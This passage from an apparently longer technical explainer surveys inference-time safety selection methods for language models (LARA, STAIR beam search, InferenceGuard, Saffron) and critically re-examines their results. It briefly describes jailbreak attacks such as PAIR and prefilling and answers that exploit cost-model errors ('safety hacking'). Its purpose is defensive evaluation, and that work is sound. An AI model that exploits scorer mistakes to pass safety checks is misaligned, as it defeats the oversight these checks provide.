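A safety-only score returns the refusal, and a helpfulness-only score returns the recipe. Most people would probably want the full warning.

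One rule is to *filter by safety and then rank by helpfulness*. In the version Wachi and colleagues study, the system discards every answer with a safety score below a threshold and returns the most helpful of the rest. If nothing passes, it abstains, and the operator can show a standard refusal. This rule returns the general advice when the maximum cost is 0.10 and the full warning when it is 0.30.

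All answers that pass count as equally safe, so the refusal no longer wins just because its cost is slightly lower. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.19, the system would reject the full warning, however useful it was. Ranking by helpfulness can also favour an unsafe answer that the filter missed, a failure Wachi and colleagues call safety hacking.

A *fixed weighted sum* has no cut-off. It returns the answer with the highest r − wc, where the operator chooses the weight w.

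| Answer | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 50 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.99 | 0.9 | **0.5** → see below | **0** |
| General advice | 3.95 | 3.5 | **1.5** | −1 |
| Full warning | 7.8 | **6** | −2 | −12 |
| Recipe | **8.3** | 2 | −26 | −61 |

The highest score in each column is in bold. At w = 50 the runner-up is also in bold, because the refusal overtakes the general advice once w passes 75. The recipe scores highest when w is below 2, the full warning from 2 to about 27, and the general advice from about 27 to 75. Changing the weight can therefore select any of the four answers, and the formula doesn't show which weight is right.

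The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If a new helpfulness model gave scores twice as large, the same w would penalise harm half as much relative to helpfulness. Because many reward models have no maximum score, enough helpfulness can outweigh any harm. At w = 10, the recipe would be selected if its helpfulness rose from 9 to above 13. STAIR's formula avoids this by lowering an unsafe answer's score as its helpfulness rises.

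### Setting the penalty from a limit on average cost

LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, also ranks answers by helpfulness minus a multiple of cost, r − λc. The difference is that the operator sets a limit τ on average cost, and a calculation finds λ. It starts from the problem that Safe RLHF solves by training:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

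Here π₀ is the policy model's distribution over answers, π is the new distribution, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. The averages are over both requests and answers.

The standard way to handle such a limit is to charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost above it. The quantity to maximise becomes

E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λτ

For a given λ, the best distribution has an explicit form:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r − λc)/β)

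Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that rises with r − λc. Substituting this back gives a function of λ alone, called the *dual*:

g(λ) = β · E_x[ ln E_y exp((r − λc)/β) ] + λτ

where the inner average is over answers from the policy model. If at least one distribution has an average cost strictly below τ, the minimum of g equals the best value in the original problem. A search over every possible distribution has become a search for one number.

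That search is easy because g is convex. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost (averaged over requests) divided by β, which is never negative. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under π_λ, so convexity also means that raising λ never raises the average cost. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, the minimum is where the average cost equals τ.

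The four answers above can serve as a tiny calibration set. Suppose they are equally likely and β is 1. The average cost under π_λ is then:

| λ | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.10 |

For a limit of 0.10, a binary search tries a value of λ, raises it if the average cost is above the limit, lowers it if the cost is below it, and halves the search interval each time. λ settles just below 30, and best-of-N with that penalty returns the general advice.

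The policy model writes several answers to each calibration prompt, and the two scorers rate each answer once. Each new λ changes only the weights, so the search doesn't require generating more answers. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for differences between these prompts and those of real users, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used a value near the top of the resulting range. The repeated calculations took about two minutes.

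They also prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. One of its terms grows exponentially with the size of the scores relative to β. Even if r, c and λ are at most about 1 and β is 1, that term is in the hundreds for 20 answers per prompt, while the average cost it is meant to bound can only lie between −1 and 1. The experiments are better evidence that the calibration works.

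### Whole answers and single tokens

The derivation applies to whole answers, because r and c score whole answers. To sample from π_λ one token at a time, a system would need to average exp((r − λc)/β) over every way the answer could continue after each possible token. This would take far too much computation, so token-level methods use a score for the partial text instead. LARA can still supply λ for these methods, but Chittepu and colleagues call using LARA this way a heuristic, and the average cost may be above or below τ.

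Chittepu and colleagues treat the interpretation of λ as exact for best-of-N. Strictly, average cost equals τ under π_λ, which draws answers at random according to their weights, whereas best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring of N answers. The two methods can therefore have different average costs, and the difference depends on N. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many candidates as there were answers per calibration prompt, because with fewer the penalty would be too strong.

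### How LARA performed

The main experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Chittepu and colleagues trained the helpfulness and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human preferences with separate labels for the two qualities. They set N to 20 and, for Llama, tried a range of cost limits. Costs are in the cost model's own units, where lower is safer and negative values are normal.

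| Limit τ | λ | Average cost of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The chosen answers met every achievable cost limit, usually by a small margin. Lowering the average cost further eventually requires a much larger λ. Increasing λ from 1.66 to 17.37 lowers the average cost by only 0.14. A limit of −5 can't be met because the policy model doesn't write enough answers with such low costs. Answers chosen with the calibrated penalty also met the cost limit in a check on Llama 3.1 8B.

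Chittepu and colleagues then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, with λ at about 0.6 for Llama. The fine-tuned baselines were Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. The inference-time baselines were best-of-N with no penalty and with a larger penalty (λ = 2), and the token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q. A helpfulness model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, each with 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

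According to these judges, best-of-N with the calibrated λ best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive with it on harmlessness, though Safe RLHF was better overall. With no penalty, the answers were highly harmful, while the larger penalty reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. The token-level methods were less helpful than the instruction-tuned model they started from. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that best-of-N comes close to fine-tuning without changing the policy model. However, it has to generate 20 answers to every request, while a fine-tuned model generates one.

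A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gave a broadly similar ranking, with the fine-tuned models ahead and best-of-N about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with λ, even when there was no penalty. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges.

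That explanation is plausible, but LARA's scorers and the Safe RLHF judges may also share mistakes, because they come from the same training recipe. Some of the measured improvement could be in features that affect only such models' scores. Human ratings of the same answers at different values of λ would help settle this. For now, there is good evidence that LARA controls its cost model's score, but weaker evidence that it makes answers safer.

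### Averages can hide very harmful answers

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost allows some very harmful answers if enough others are harmless. Suppose one request in ten is like the one about cleaning products, and the other nine always get answers with zero cost. If the system always returns the recipe for that one request, the average cost is 0.07. That is within the limit of 0.10, so LARA would set λ to 0 and the system would return the recipe.

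The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the mix of calibration prompts. Calibrating on ordinary traffic may produce almost no penalty, while calibrating on harmful requests may produce one that makes ordinary answers less useful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling average cost can miss rare but severe failures. A filter that rejects any answer above a maximum cost could reduce this risk, though it would make errors of its own.

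### A penalty that starts at a threshold

Pandit and colleagues use a rule that falls between a filter and a weighted sum. An answer pays nothing for cost up to a threshold d and a fixed price for each unit above it:

score = r − λ · max(c − d, 0)

With d = 0.10, the refusal and the general advice in the example receive no penalty. The full warning is selected for λ between 2 and 40, and the general advice is selected for larger values. The refusal is never selected, because the general advice is more helpful and also below the threshold. An ordinary weighted sum would select the refusal if the weight were large enough.

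The rule also limits the cost of the chosen answer for each request. Suppose helpfulness lies between 0 and R, and at least one of the N candidates has a cost of at most d. If λ is at least R/ε, the chosen answer has a cost of at most d + ε. This holds because an answer with a higher cost would score below R − λε, which is at most 0, while the safe candidate scores at least 0. With helpfulness between 0 and 10, keeping the cost no more than 0.05 above the threshold d requires a λ of 200. Pandit and colleagues state the result for helpfulness scores between −R and R, but the argument then needs twice the λ, because the safe candidate could score as low as −R.

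This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the average, but it applies to the cost model's score, not to actual harm. It also gives no protection when all N candidates score above the threshold, which is likely under a strong jailbreak.

Pandit and colleagues tested the rule with N = 10 on 80 random prompts from their own collection, which includes many jailbreaks. They applied it to two policy models, one trained with their method and one with Safe RLHF, and a human expert judged the chosen answers.

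| Chosen answer | Their model | Safe RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 of 80 | 49 of 80 |
| Helpful | 73 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Safe and helpful | 73 of 80 | 44 of 80 |

The large gap doesn't show that the selection rule works, because different models wrote the candidates and there was no comparison with N = 1. Another of their experiments allows a rough comparison. On prompts from the same collection, single answers from their model were safe 93.6 per cent of the time and both safe and helpful 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95 and 91 per cent for best-of-10. For the Safe RLHF model, single answers were safe 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for best-of-10. The prompts may have differed, and with only 80 of them, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Still, nearly all of the advantage seems to come from how Pandit and colleagues trained the policy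 model, and very little from choosing among ten answers.

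## Beam search over reasoning steps and blocks of text

Unlike best-of-N, beam search can drop weak candidates before they are finished. Whether this makes the final answer safer depends on how well the score of an unfinished answer predicts the safety of the finished one.

### How the search works

The operator sets the beam width K and the number of successors m. The search keeps K partial answers at a time, and the policy model writes m possible next steps for each. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on the reliability of PRMs, describes the usual procedure, in which every round produces K × m candidates and the search keeps the best K, until the answers are complete.

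A step can be a unit of reasoning, as in STAIR, or a block with a fixed number of tokens. Shorter steps let the search prune more often, but they require more PRM scores, each based on less new text.

Beam search can rank partial answers by adding up the scores of the steps so far or by predicting how the finished answer will turn out. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tests both methods on reasoning problems. For safety, the first corresponds roughly to harm already in the text and the second to harm expected in the finished answer.

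Pruning also requires two kinds of comparison, which *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) distinguishes. Some candidates differ only in their last step, while others have only the request in common. A PRM that has only learned to compare next steps may be unreliable on the second kind. The paper's reward model estimates the probability of a correct final answer given the text so far, which puts all candidates on one scale. In beam search on two sets of mathematics problems, it gave the highest accuracy with two Qwen models and in most of the tests with Llama 3.1 8B. STAIR's PRM should also handle both comparisons, because its training pairs did not have to share their earlier steps.

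### When early scores help and when they mislead

A simple example shows why beam search can outperform best-of-N. Suppose every answer has four steps, each step is safe with probability 0.5, and one unsafe step makes the whole answer unsafe. A single sample is then safe one time in 16. Best-of-8 with a perfect reward model returns a safe answer 40 per cent of the time. Beam search with K = 2 and m = 4 also generates 32 steps, but with a perfect PRM it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. It succeeds more often because it needs only a safe candidate in each round, while best-of-8 needs all four steps of one sample to be safe.

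The result reverses if the PRM ranks the first three steps at random and judges only the finished answers correctly. Each of the two partial answers the search keeps then has a one in eight chance of being safe before the last step, so the search succeeds at most 25 per cent of the time. That is worse than best-of-8, which is unaffected because it scores only finished answers.

The gain also disappears when the policy model is already fairly safe. If each step is safe with probability 0.97, a single answer is safe 89 per cent of the time, and both methods would almost never fail with a perfect reward model.

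A search can discard the opening that leads to the best answer even when its estimate of each opening's average reward is perfectly accurate. Under STAIR's reward, a bare refusal scores 1. Suppose an opening leads to a safe and helpful answer (which scores 3) 60 per cent of the time and to working instructions (which score −3) otherwise. Its average is 0.6, so a search that keeps only one candidate would choose the refusal, even though the PRM might have separated the good continuations from the bad ones a step later.

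*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a formal example of the same problem. In an answer of H steps, beam search discards the better branch by the halfway point for every beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), even though the scores have no estimation errors. With 20 steps, even a beam of width 512 discards it. The example is artificial, but it shows that better estimates or a moderately wider beam will not always be enough.

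Real scores contain errors, and pruning favours candidates that are scored too high. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a single overrated candidate can cause a search that keeps only one candidate to fail, while a beam of width w fails only when overrated candidates fill all w places. A wider beam therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The analysis concerns mathematics, but the argument applies to any imperfect score.

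The candidates in a beam also tend to become alike. With a width of 2, the search can keep two continuations of the same opening after one round. Every later candidate then starts with that opening, including any flaw the PRM missed. Best-of-N doesn't have this weakness because it draws its answers independently.

### What search added to STAIR

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had already trained to reason about safety. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and used the STAIR PRM to choose among the candidates. The baseline was a single answer from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

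They measured safety with the StrongReject goodness score, using GPT-4o as the judge and averaging over two kinds of jailbreak, PAIR and PAP. In PAIR, an attacking language model repeatedly rewrites the request. In the chosen version of PAP, the request misrepresents its purpose. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of mostly ordinary requests on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

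To compare the methods fairly, they measured compute by the number of reasoning steps the policy model writes. By this measure, best-of-8 uses eight times as much compute as one greedy answer. Beam search with a width of 2 and 4 successors uses the same amount, because it writes eight candidates for each step. The measure leaves out the PRM, which is as large as the policy model and has to produce eight scores per step for this beam search, compared with eight in total for best-of-8.

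Both methods raised the goodness score by about 0.06 and the AlpacaEval win rate, which measures helpfulness, by more than 3 percentage points. A search that simply favoured refusals would probably have lowered the win rate. But AlpacaEval contains few harmless requests that look dangerous, and Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so we can't tell from this experiment whether search increased over-refusal.

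Most of STAIR's safety came from training, as the scores at each stage show.

| Stage | Goodness score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4054 | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning examples | 0.6536 | 31.2% |
| After one round of training on search trees | 0.6955 | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.7973 | 36.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.8798 | 38.7% |
| With beam search added | 0.9391 | Over 41% |

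Training accounts for 0.47 of the total rise of 0.53, or about 89 per cent, and beam search added the remaining 0.06. Beam search still improved the trained model substantially, halving the gap to a perfect score from 0.12 to 0.06. Most of this gain must have come on PAIR, where the trained model scored 0.79, because it had already reached 0.97 on PAP.

Zhang and colleagues compare the final score with 0.9359 for Claude 3.5, the safest commercial model they tested. Gemini 1.5 scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.38. Matching Claude 3.5 on these attacks was impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model at the time, but the lead of 0.003 is too small to be meaningful. The comparison is also between answers chosen by search and ordinary output from Claude. It covers only two attacks, both from a period when commercial models were much easier to jailbreak this way than the best ones are now.

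Beam search did not clearly beat best-of-N here, although the calculation above suggests that it could. Two likely reasons are that the trained model was already fairly safe and that its reasoning can be very short. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a single reasoning step and then refuses, so a beam search could choose at only two points.

The failures that remain with eight samples either are concentrated in requests that the model nearly always answers unsafely, or occur because the PRM sometimes scores an unsafe answer above a safe one. If unsafe answers occurred independently across samples and the PRM never erred, eight samples would have removed almost all of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report which explanation is correct. Scoring all eight answers to each failed request with the judge would show this, because the PRM made an error if at least one of the eight was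 safe.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the search on the original Llama, so the experiment also can't show how the PRM would affect a model without STAIR's training. Conventional search methods did worse than best-of-N in the tests reported in *Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*, a workshop paper on Saffron.

### A safety budget for every answer

Unlike STAIR's PRM, which combines safety and helpfulness in one score, InferenceGuard keeps the two separate. It gives every answer a fixed safety budget and looks for the most helpful answer that stays within it. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues described the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), and a journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, followed in 2026.

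A cost model assigns a safety cost to the text as the policy model writes it. The system starts with a budget d and updates the remaining amount z after each token:

z₀ = d, z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ

Here c_t is the safety cost at token t, and γ is a discount factor (0.999 in the experiments). Ignoring the discount, an answer with a budget of 10 and token costs of 2, 0, 5 and 4 would have 8, 8, 3 and then −1 left, so it would exceed its budget at the fourth token.

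The remaining budget becomes part of the *state*, the information on which the search bases its next choice. Ji and colleagues then replace the task cost, which is the helpfulness score with its sign reversed, by

- the ordinary task cost if z > 0,
- infinity if z ≤ 0.

An infinite penalty outweighs any amount of helpfulness. The problem no longer has a separate safety limit, so standard methods for planning a sequence of decisions apply. The program uses a large number n instead of infinity.

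This works like the filter in the previous section, but it also applies to unfinished answers. The budget applies to each answer separately, whereas Chittepu and colleagues limit the average cost, so answers under the budget can't offset one that exceeds it.

The budget tracks only the harm so far. To look ahead, InferenceGuard can use a *critic*, a network that predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within budget and what its final task cost will be. The critic takes the policy model's internal activations as input instead of the text. The policy model computes these anyway, so the critic can be small, with about 0.7 billion parameters compared with 7 billion for the policy models in the experiments.

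To train the critic, Ji and colleagues sampled five answers from the policy model for each training prompt and scored them with a cost model and a reward model. The critic learned to predict those scores from earlier points in the same answers, so it is a PRM that estimates expected harm and helpfulness.

The search itself proceeds in blocks of 32 tokens. The policy model writes N = 128 candidate blocks in each round, and the search keeps the best quarter. When only the critic is available for unfinished answers, the rules for scoring are:

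- If the critic gives an unfinished answer a probability above 0.5 of ending within budget, its score is the predicted task cost.
- If the probability is lower, it receives the penalty n.
- A finished answer receives its actual task cost if some budget remains, and n if none does.

If the cost model can score partial text, the search can check the running budget directly, with or without the critic. Using the cost model and the critic together combines the backward-looking and forward-looking scores described earlier.

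When no candidate in a round is safe, the policy model tries again without using any token that appeared at the same position in a failed candidate. The experiments allowed two attempts per round. If the second also fails, the search continues with the candidates it has, so it can return an answer that is over budget. An operator could return a standard refusal at that point instead.

### What "almost surely safe" means

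In probability theory, an event happens *almost surely* if its probability is 1. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the problem with the infinite penalty stays within the budget almost surely. The proof has four premises:

1. Safety costs are never negative. An answer that has overspent therefore can't earn its budget back.
2. The policy model's internal activations contain enough information to determine the costs and the next state. A policy that is optimal for a critic reading the activations is then also optimal for the text.
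3. The costs are bounded for every finite penalty n, and the costs and transitions meet some technical conditions on continuity. Together with a finite vocabulary, this ensures that an optimal policy exists for each n and that its value approaches the right limit as n grows.
4. With the infinite penalty, the optimal policy has a finite average cost.

The optimal value for a given n satisfies the *Bellman equation*, the basic rule of sequential decision-making:

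V(h, z) = min over y of [ C(h, z, y) + γ · V(h′, z′) ]

Here h is the activations, z is the remaining budget, y is the next token, and C is the task cost including the penalty. After that token, the activations and budget are h′ and z′. The best token at each point has the lowest sum of immediate cost and discounted future value.

To finish the proof, suppose the optimal policy had some chance p > 0 of exceeding the budget. Every answer that does so has infinite cost, so the average cost would be infinite, however small p is. But the average is finite by premise 4, so p must be 0.

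The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows mostly from the fourth premise, because a finite average cost already implies that the probability of exceeding the budget is 0. The premise is also easy to satisfy in theory. An optimal policy can choose any token in the vocabulary, so it can always write a plain refusal, which should have a very low cost.

The actual system chooses among blocks sampled from the language model, using a finite penalty and a critic that makes mistakes, so it doesn't follow the optimal policy. The theorem shows that the budget and the infinite penalty define the right goal, but it doesn't bound how often such a system will fail. Experiments have to measure how close the search comes to that goal.

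The first premise, that safety costs are non-negative, may not hold either. Ji and colleagues consider it natural, but the average costs in their results are often below zero because the cost model gives harmless text negative values. Unless the program sets these values to zero before updating the budget, harmless text could increase the remaining budget and leave room for harmful text later.

Finally, like Pandit and colleagues' guarantee, the theorem limits the cost model's score and not actual harm.

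### InferenceGuard's results

Ji and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models. Alpaca has no safety training, while Beaver v3, from the Safe RLHF project, has a good deal. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-testing dataset with 37,400 training and 3,400 test samples, and counted an answer as safe if its total cost was at most 10.

The main baselines were best-of-N and beam search, each in two versions. One added a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of safety cost to the task cost, and the other used the safety budget. Ji and colleagues also tested ARGS, which chooses one token at a time with a reward model, and RE-Control, which adjusts the policy model's activations during generation. Higher rewards mean more helpful answers according to a reward model. Where two values of N appear, the first is for Alpaca and the second for Beaver.

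| Method | Alpaca: safe | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: safe | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| RE-Control, fixed penalty | 29.7% | 6.19 | 2 | 75.9% | 5.91 | 2.6 |
| Best-of-N, fixed penalty (N = 500, 200) | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-N, budget (N = 500, 200) | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search, fixed penalty (N = 128) | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
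| Beam search, budget (N = 128) | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS, safety cost only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard without critic (N = 128) | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic (N = 128) | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

On Alpaca, InferenceGuard tripled the share of safe answers and made them somewhat more helpful. About one answer in 11 still exceeded the budget, despite 128 candidates per round and a theorem about near-certain safety. No answer exceeded the budget on Beaver, which was safe three times in four without search, so the candidates nearly always included a safe continuation.

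The critic contributed little to these gains. Beam search with the budget reached 58.9 per cent on Alpaca, and InferenceGuard without its critic reached 88.1 per cent with the same number of candidates. The main difference between the two seems to be that InferenceGuard makes a second attempt with the failed tokens blocked. Adding the critic raised the result by only another 3 percentage points. This suggests that the hardest part is getting a model without safety training to write a safe continuation at all. As safety rose, the average reward fell from 8.29 to 7.08 and then to 6.81.

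The fixed-penalty results also show that many answers can be unsafe even when the average cost is low. On Alpaca, beam search with N = 256 and a fixed penalty had an average cost of −1.28, lower than the −1.01 for InferenceGuard with the critic. Yet only 52 per cent of its answers stayed within the budget, compared with 91 per cent for InferenceGuard. The penalty kept rewarding extra caution in answers that were already safe, while others exceeded the budget.

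Ji and colleagues didn't calibrate the penalty to the budget, so a better value might have narrowed the gap. The only stronger penalty they tried, 10 instead of 5 for best-of-500, raised the share of safe answers from 52 to just 54 per cent, which gives little reason to expect a large change.

The ARGS results show why a safety rate should be read alongside a measure of quality. When ARGS used only the safety cost, it scored better on safety than every version of best-of-N and beam search, but its rewards were close to zero. Many of its answers were very short, and the examples in the paper are ungrammatical fragments. Ji and colleagues also tried the budget with ARGS and found that it didn't help. The budget has no effect until it runs out, and by then ARGS has no other candidate to switch to because it keeps only one partial answer.

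The experiment's biggest weakness is that the same cost model guided the search and decided whether the answers were safe, so an answer that exploited a mistake in the model would pass both times. The 100 per cent for Beaver therefore means that the cost model rated every answer safe, which is much weaker evidence than people finding every answer safe. Even if the cost model were always right, 3,400 safe answers out of 3,400 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.1 per cent. It would be useful to have people or an independent judge model rate a sample of the answers that passed.

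The search was also slow. On Nvidia V100 graphics cards, which were already old in 2025, Alpaca took 71 seconds to answer with the critic and 1.1 seconds without it. Beaver took 39 seconds with the critic and 1.2 without it. The listed maximum depth of 128 appears to be in tokens, which would mean four rounds per answer. The policy model would then write up to 16,384 tokens to produce a 128-token reply, not counting second attempts. STAIR's comparison used a much smaller increase, at eight times the normal number of steps.

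Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, but Ji and colleagues left them for future work. The 91 and 100 per cent figures therefore apply to plainly worded requests, and a strong jailbreak would make safe continuations rarer, as Alpaca's lack of safety training did. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, by Tan, Dong and colleagues, addresses strong jailbreaks with a method called SEAT. SEAT also accumulates risk over the answer and uses a reward to choose between branches, and it aims to refuse fewer harmless requests as well.

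## Token-level search and the cost of calling the reward model

InferenceGuard scores its candidates once every 32 tokens, and STAIR's beam search scores them after each reasoning step. A search can also choose at every token, which lets it drop a harmful continuation at the first bad word. But it needs a score for every token it considers, so it may have to call a PRM hundreds of times for one short answer. Saffron (from "safe multifurcation") also chooses at every token but avoids most of these calls.

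### Tree search did worse than best-of-N

Qiu and colleagues first tested existing search methods against a prefilling attack, with Llama 3 8B as the policy model and Llama Guard 3 1B as the PRM. The requests came from Harmful HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built by having a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 330 harmful instructions. The attack supplied ten tokens of a compliant answer, and the policy model wrote at most 32 more.

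With about 90 TFLOP per request, best-of-N had an attack success rate of roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for Rebase, a beam search, and about 80 per cent for DeAL, which served as the MCTS method. This was surprising because both tree searches do well on mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues call the problem the *exploration–efficiency dilemma*. A search has to try many tokens to find safe ones, but every token it tries requires another PRM call. The lack of a single right answer to vote on may also explain why tree search works less well for safety than for mathematics. It doesn't explain why tree search performed worse than best-of-N, which had no majority vote here either.

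### What a PRM call costs

The usual estimate is two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3 8B, the policy model, uses about 0.016 TFLOP to compute the probabilities for one next token. Llama Guard 3 1B, the PRM, has about 1.2 billion parameters (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*), so it uses about 0.0024 TFLOP per token. The PRM has to process each candidate token separately, so with ten candidates it uses about 0.024 TFLOP, 50% more than the policy model.

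Caching reduces the computation needed to score candidate tokens with a reward model. In most language models, the internal representation of a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a program can store the representations of the text so far and compute only the new token's. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a reward model with this property to guide a policy model token by token. For k candidates at each of m positions, caching cuts the number of tokens the reward model processes from the order of km² to the order of km. With ten candidates and 32 positions, the reward model processes 320 tokens instead of 5,280, not counting the request.

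The relative sizes of the two models matter just as much. Deng and Raffel estimated that a small GPT-2 reward model made decoding take 3.4 times as much compute when the policy model was GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much when it was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. By the arithmetic above, using Llama Guard 3 1B to score ten candidates would add about 18 per cent to the compute of a 65-billion-parameter policy model, compared with 150 per cent when the policy model is Llama 3 8B. The dilemma is therefore much milder for large policy models, which Qiu and colleagues didn't test.

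### An efficiency measure with an arbitrary limit

To show that more exploration makes a search less efficient, Qiu and colleagues varied how much two searches explored. For a standard beam search they changed the number of children, meaning the continuations it tries for each partial answer. For MCTS they changed the number of steps it looks ahead. They then calculated

ScalEff = ln(L / C) / ASR

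where C is the compute used, L is an upper limit on compute, and ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1. A search gets a higher ScalEff if it is cheaper or safer. They set L to 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 for MCTS. The last column below recalculates the measure with a limit of 5,000 for both.

| Search | TFLOP | ASR | ScalEff as published | ScalEff with L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 2 children | 122.12 | 0.781 | 1.804 | 4.75 |
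| Beam search, 4 children | 319.54 | 0.562 | 0.796 | 4.89 |
| MCTS, no lookahead | 80.70 | 0.906 | 0.237 | 4.55 |
| MCTS, 2 steps of lookahead | 86.92 | 0.875 | 0.160 | 4.63 |

In the published column, more exploration cuts ScalEff by more than half for beam search and by about a third for MCTS. With the higher limit, more exploration raises it in both cases. The reason is that a large L makes the logarithms nearly equal, so the lower ASR decides the comparison. If the two searches have compute C₁ and C₂ and attack success rates A₁ and A₂, the order reverses where

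ln L = (A₁ ln C₂ − A₂ ln C₁) / (A₁ − A₂)

This gives about 3,800 TFLOP for beam search and about 700 for MCTS. Qiu and colleagues don't relate L to any real budget, so the measure can support either conclusion.

The sample was also small. Qiu and colleagues used a 10 per cent subset of Harmful HEx-PHI, and all four rates are multiples of 1/32, which implies 32 prompts. The two MCTS runs therefore differ by one harmful answer.

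Comparing the methods directly at given amounts of compute is more convincing, because it does not require a value for L. Beam search with four children had an ASR of 56 per cent after using about 320 TFLOP, while best-of-N reached about 50 per cent with 90 TFLOP. The comparison used only 32 prompts, but this beam search was fairly clearly a poor use of compute.

### Are the calls to blame?

The compute used by PRM calls can't easily account for the whole gap. With two children and full caching, the PRM would add only 0.0048 TFLOP to each policy step of 0.016 TFLOP, or 30 per cent. Excluding those calls would reduce the total from 122 TFLOP to about 94. Best-of-N had an ASR of about 50 per cent at that level, compared with 78 per cent for this beam search.

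Doubling the number of children also multiplied the total compute by 2.6. Doubling the PRM calls alone could at most have doubled the total, so something else must also have grown. Either the calls in this experiment used far more compute than necessary, or the search also made poor selections.

There is good reason to suspect that token-level search will make bad choices. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, names compute and reward quality as the two main bottlenecks for tree search in language models. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) points out that a reward model trained on full answers, as Llama Guard was, may legitimately score every partial answer zero and put the whole reward at the end. A token-level search would then get no guidance until the answer was complete. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it scores only finished answers.

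Saffron's success is some evidence for the explanation based on compute. It uses a model that imitates Llama Guard's scores for partial answers, and it does better than best-of-N, so those scores must contain useful information. However, Saffron also changes which tokens the search may consider and sets a minimum answer length. A cleaner test would be to run the same beam search twice, once with Llama Guard and once with the model that imitates it, and report safety and compute separately. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

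### One call for every possible next token

Saffron replaces the PRM with a *multifurcation reward model* (MRM). Let s be the request and the answer so far, and let a be a possible next token. A PRM needs the extended text sa as input and returns one score, R(sa). The MRM takes only s and returns a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Training makes each entry approximate the PRM's score:

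M(s)ₐ ≈ R(sa)

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with the text "to make a". A single call to their reward model returns −5.4 for "bomb", 1.2 for "plan" and 3.7 for "cake", and the search continues with "cake". A process reward model (PRM) would have needed three calls, one for each word.

The MRM requires almost no change to a language model's architecture, because a language model already produces one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are normally converted into probabilities, but the MRM uses them as rewards. One call to the MRM uses about 0.0024 TFLOP, regardless of the number of candidates. With ten candidates per position, the policy model and the MRM together use about 0.018 TFLOP for each partial answer, compared with 0.040 for a PRM with caching. Replacing the PRM with the MRM is therefore enough to save slightly more than half the compute, and it saves more if the search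 considers more tokens.

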